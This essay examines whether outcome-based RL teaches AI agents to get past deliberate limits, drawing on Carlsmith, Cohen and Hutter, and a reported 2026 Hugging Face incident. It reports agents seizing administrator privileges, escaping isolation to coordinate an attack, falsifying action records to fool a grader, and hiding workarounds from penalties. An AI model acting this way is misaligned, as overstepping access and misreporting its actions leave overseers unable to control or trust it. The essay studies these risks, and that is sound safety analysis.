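Outcome training rewards an agent for getting past whatever stands between it and a finished task. Often the obstacle is one of the agent's own mistakes, but it may also be a permission the agent lacks or a person who tells it to stop. The training that teaches an agent to recover could therefore also teach it to persist where nobody wants it to. This inference has three steps:

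1. Outcome training makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that got past an obstacle.
2. The agent extends this behavior from accidental obstacles to deliberate ones, such as rules, access limits and human intervention.
3. Agents that treat deliberate limits this way become dangerous once they are capable enough to get past them.

The first step describes how outcome RL works. The second is a claim about generalization and could be false, since a driver who has learned to steer back from the grass hasn't learned to drive through a roadblock. The third depends on what else the agent can do and how well it understands people.

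### Carlsmith's criterion

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a kind of system that would make the third step serious. Such a system has *advanced capabilities*, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It does *agentic planning*, using a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve its objectives. It also has *strategic awareness*, meaning that its model covers what would happen if it gained more power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

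Power helps with almost any objective, so such a system would have a reason to seek it even if training had never rewarded power-seeking. Carlsmith argues that developers have strong incentives to build these systems, and that it may be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that merely look attractive to deploy. In 2021 he estimated about a 5 percent chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

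This argument doesn't need the second step of the inference, in which an agent extends a habit from one obstacle to another. A planning agent only has to foresee that it can't finish the task if someone turns it off.

Carlsmith's criterion requires planning, so recovery alone doesn't meet it. A thermostat brings a room back to the set temperature after every disturbance, but he excludes thermostats because they don't plan. He also excludes a system that merely writes out a plan, unless it does so to promote its own objectives. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans, but its model covers only the Go board. The implications for AI risk therefore depend on whether training agents to recover produces planning, especially planning that takes people into account.

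### A refused write

Suppose a software agent tries to save a repaired file but fails because it lacks permission to write to the folder. The agent may try again, ask the user for permission, or stop and report the problem. It may also look for a way around the restriction, for example by changing the folder's permissions. At least three mechanisms could lead it to do that.

The first is a reflex. If overriding permissions often preceded success in training, the agent may now override them whenever it is refused, without predicting what will follow. Carlsmith gives the human example of pulling a hand away from a hot stove.

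The second is a copied routine. Engineers' transcripts may show them checking who owns the folder, changing the permissions and saving again, and an imitator learns this sequence. If the transcripts also show engineers asking a colleague when the folder belongs to someone else, the imitator learns that habit too.

In the third, the agent predicts the result of each available action and picks the one most likely to get the task finished. It can find a workaround that nobody demonstrated and that never occurred in training.

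All three agents could issue the same command, so a researcher has to change the situation to tell them apart. Suppose the agent learns that the tests will also accept the file in another folder, where it's allowed to write. The agent with the reflex still overrides the permissions, while the planner uses the other folder. If the agent sees a notice that the administrator ends any session that changes permissions, a planner whose only goal is to finish the task may look for a method the administrator won't notice. How the agent with the copied routine responds depends on what engineers did after such notices.

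The mechanisms also need different remedies. A developer who sees the reflex can train the agent out of it, because it takes the same form each time. But a planner can search for another workaround if the developer blocks one. Carlsmith warns that the boundaries between the mechanisms are blurry, since all complex thinking consists of simpler steps, and an agent may use different mechanisms at different times.

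### What the score favors

Outcome RL reinforces any of these mechanisms when it leads to success. A reflex is enough if the same obstacle keeps coming up. Planning helps more when obstacles vary and early actions have late effects, as in the long tasks customers would pay for.

Whether the agent learns to ask or to go around a refusal depends on the score. Let q be the chance that a workaround passes the tests, d the chance that the grader detects it, c the penalty if it does, and a the average score for asking. Training favors the workaround over asking if:

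$$q-dc>a$$

In a simulated task with a pass-or-fail score and nobody to answer questions, both a and c are 0, so any workaround that sometimes succeeds scores higher on average than asking. Suppose q is 0.5, and the developer adds a penalty of 1 that the grader applies to 30 percent of workarounds. The workaround then scores 0.2 on average, so the agent does better by asking if asking earns 0.3. But if the agent learns to hide the workaround and detection falls to 10 percent, the workaround's average rises to 0.4, which is again higher than the score for asking, so a penalty that the agent can evade also rewards concealment.

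Rewarding the agent for stopping can also teach it to give up on tasks it could solve. For example, a reward of 0.3 for stopping has this effect on a hard task that the agent can solve honestly 25 percent of the time. The developer has to reward stopping only on tasks that are impossible or forbidden, which requires knowing which tasks those are.

Broken tasks are especially harmful. Suppose a task has no honest solution, and nine of ten attempts stop or ask while one works around the refusal and passes. With the average score as the baseline, the workaround gets a weight of +0.9 and each honest attempt gets −0.1, so training makes honest stopping less likely. On a task that honest attempts can pass, the workaround has a smaller advantage or none.

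OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a case much like the refused write. OpenAI asked an agent in training to publish a post on a local test site with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a positive reward. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

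### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a very capable imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that gained such control and accepted human extinction would be a terrible imitation, and training pushes an imitator toward behavior that nobody can distinguish from a human's.

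The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an imitator able to simulate a person pursuing a goal must itself contain the ability to pursue goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people requires only the ability to pursue goals as people do, fairly well but a bit lazily, without searching through every possible means. They add that a part of the network can work out a plan without carrying it out.

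David Krueger raised the possibility that "achieve X" is a simpler description of human actions than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first and pursue X without human limits. Cohen and Hutter answer that a capable learner could tell the two apart, because no human in the data ever took over the world to ensure that they finished a task.

A third objection, based on work by Hubinger and colleagues, is that training might produce a hidden planner that imitates people until deployment and then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a network would also need a part that computes what a human would do. During training the planner would only pass along that part's output, so training would tend to replace the planner with something more useful. They say this argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design.

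Their conclusion still allows for a lot of harm short of extinction. People evade rules, guess passwords and override permissions when a deadline is close, and an imitator can copy this behavior. If its output goes straight to a computer's command line, the computer carries out the copied plan. An imitator might even count as a planner under Carlsmith's definition, which requires only behavior close enough to planning to support the same predictions.

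The argument also compares the system with a single person, but a company can run thousands of copies of an imitator at once. No human has been in that situation, so the training data provide little evidence about what the copies would do together.

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with RL agents and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. They recommend restricting the spread of sufficiently capable long-term planners while treating imitators more leniently.

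### When most behavior comes from reward

A forum post, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, applies a similar contrast to language models. Training a model only to predict human text puts little pressure on it to exceed human ability and doesn't train it to plan ahead, and people can read its reasoning. Outcome RL rewards planning and removes human ability as a reference point. It also makes the written reasoning less trustworthy, because the model is rewarded for the result and may use harmless-looking words to carry information that a reader misses. The post accepts RL that makes a model more helpful without greatly increasing its capabilities.

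The concern is greater for agents that learn almost everything from reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that such agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to act as people do, including with ordinary courtesy and respect for rules. An agent trained only on reward can observe that people leave locked folders alone, but it will do the same only if that has tended to bring reward.

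Developers currently deal with bad behavior by watching for it, changing the reward and retraining. This method assumes that the developer notices the behavior and can still change the agent. Supporters of outcome training can reasonably expect it to keep working, since a model that can learn to get mathematics right can also learn that cheating scores badly, and customers have little use for an agent that cheats. But a strategically aware planner could treat retraining as one more obstacle and behave well while the developer is watching. Even consistent success with weaker agents would not rule this out.

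Shorter-term goals would reduce the risk. An agent that earns reward only for the next hour's result has less reason to prepare for an intervention next week. But it would also be worse at the long tasks that make agents valuable.

### How far training moves a model

The main reply to the forum post is that today's language-model agents start from imitation. Outcome RL may mostly strengthen abilities the model already had, as Yue and colleagues concluded, and developers can penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior. A model that stays close to human text should keep most human habits.

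But a policy can stay close on average and still change a decisive choice. Suppose the original model overrides a refused write once in 1,000 cases, and outcome training raises this to 90 percent. The KL divergence from the original model at that one choice is:

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.999}\approx 5.9$$

If nothing else changes in a 20,000-token attempt, the average divergence is about 0.0003 per token. Even after fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' student diverged from its teacher by more than 300 times as much. A small average divergence from imitation is therefore weak evidence about what an agent does when it encounters a rule.

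Experiments on reward hacking test the second step of the inference more directly. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that discovered reward hacks during RL on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats the experiment with other models, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the result depended on Anthropic's own models and training methods. In both settings it reproduces, the models first learn about possible hacks from a prompt or fine-tuning documents. The experiments therefore don't show how often models would begin hacking unaided, but they suggest that what a model learns from cheating can affect its behavior on other tasks.

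### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how persistent capable agents can be. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into programs through specified flaws and retrieve a hidden code from each. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible.

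*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside account from METR and Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could get a passing grade on impossible tasks. Unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

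This behavior is hard to explain as a reflex. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without breaking into anything. They continued for days because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the codes. Acting on a model of the grader, even a wrong one, comes close to what Carlsmith means by planning. Some agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell from the agents' reasoning, the falsification was meant to fool the automatic grader, not people.

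The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and over 90 percent of those active on the message board at the time joined anyway. A few refused on ethical grounds. One agent paused because it judged an action unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

There is less evidence that the agents resisted people. After Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, one agent considered creating a new credential but found it lacked the access and waited. Another told the others that the route was closed. In the passages that Wijk and colleagues quote, neither tried to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

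The incident isn't enough to show that outcome training caused the persistence. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts, which is consistent with the first step of the inference. But OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents, given them unusually large reasoning budgets and left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's product instructions and software reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, so how far an agent goes beyond its task depends on more than its training.

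Willison (2026), a software developer, suspects that RL with automatically checked rewards is key to what went wrong. Testing this would require training the same model without those rewards and giving it the same tasks. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI removed some information about the model's training from their report. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require access to the models and training data, and ideally experiments that remove parts of the data to measure their effect.

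OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the formula above, this raises *a*, the score for asking. OpenAI hasn't yet reported how well these graders work.

### Imitators far from their data

OpenAI's technical report also says that the message board took the models outside their normal training conditions. The incident may therefore be partly a case of covariate shift, the same problem that makes imitators unreliable, so an agent that has never learned to recover isn't necessarily safer than one that has.

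Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns an advanced imitator that copies people well. An ordinary imitator may copy people well only in situations close to its training data. If its attempt to write to a folder is refused, six retries fail and it records the wrong cause, its history may not resemble anything a person has produced. It might then repeat the command forever or delete the folder to clear the error. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in a model's history made further errors more likely, and a history full of broken rules might similarly lead to more rule-breaking.

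Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of damage from the kind he fears most. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it. Similarly, a confused imitator can destroy the only copy of a file, but it won't plan to keep its access when someone tries to revoke it, so people can stop it more easily if they notice in time.

Developers may not have to choose between these hazards, because an expert can teach recovery without rewarding every way past an obstacle. The expert can show the agent how to repair a mistake, or how to ask for permission when the system refuses a write. This works only if the expert respects the refusal. If the expert is another model that learned workarounds from outcomes, the agent can learn them from its corrections. OpenAI now plans to check the alignment of models it uses as teachers, even if it never releases them.
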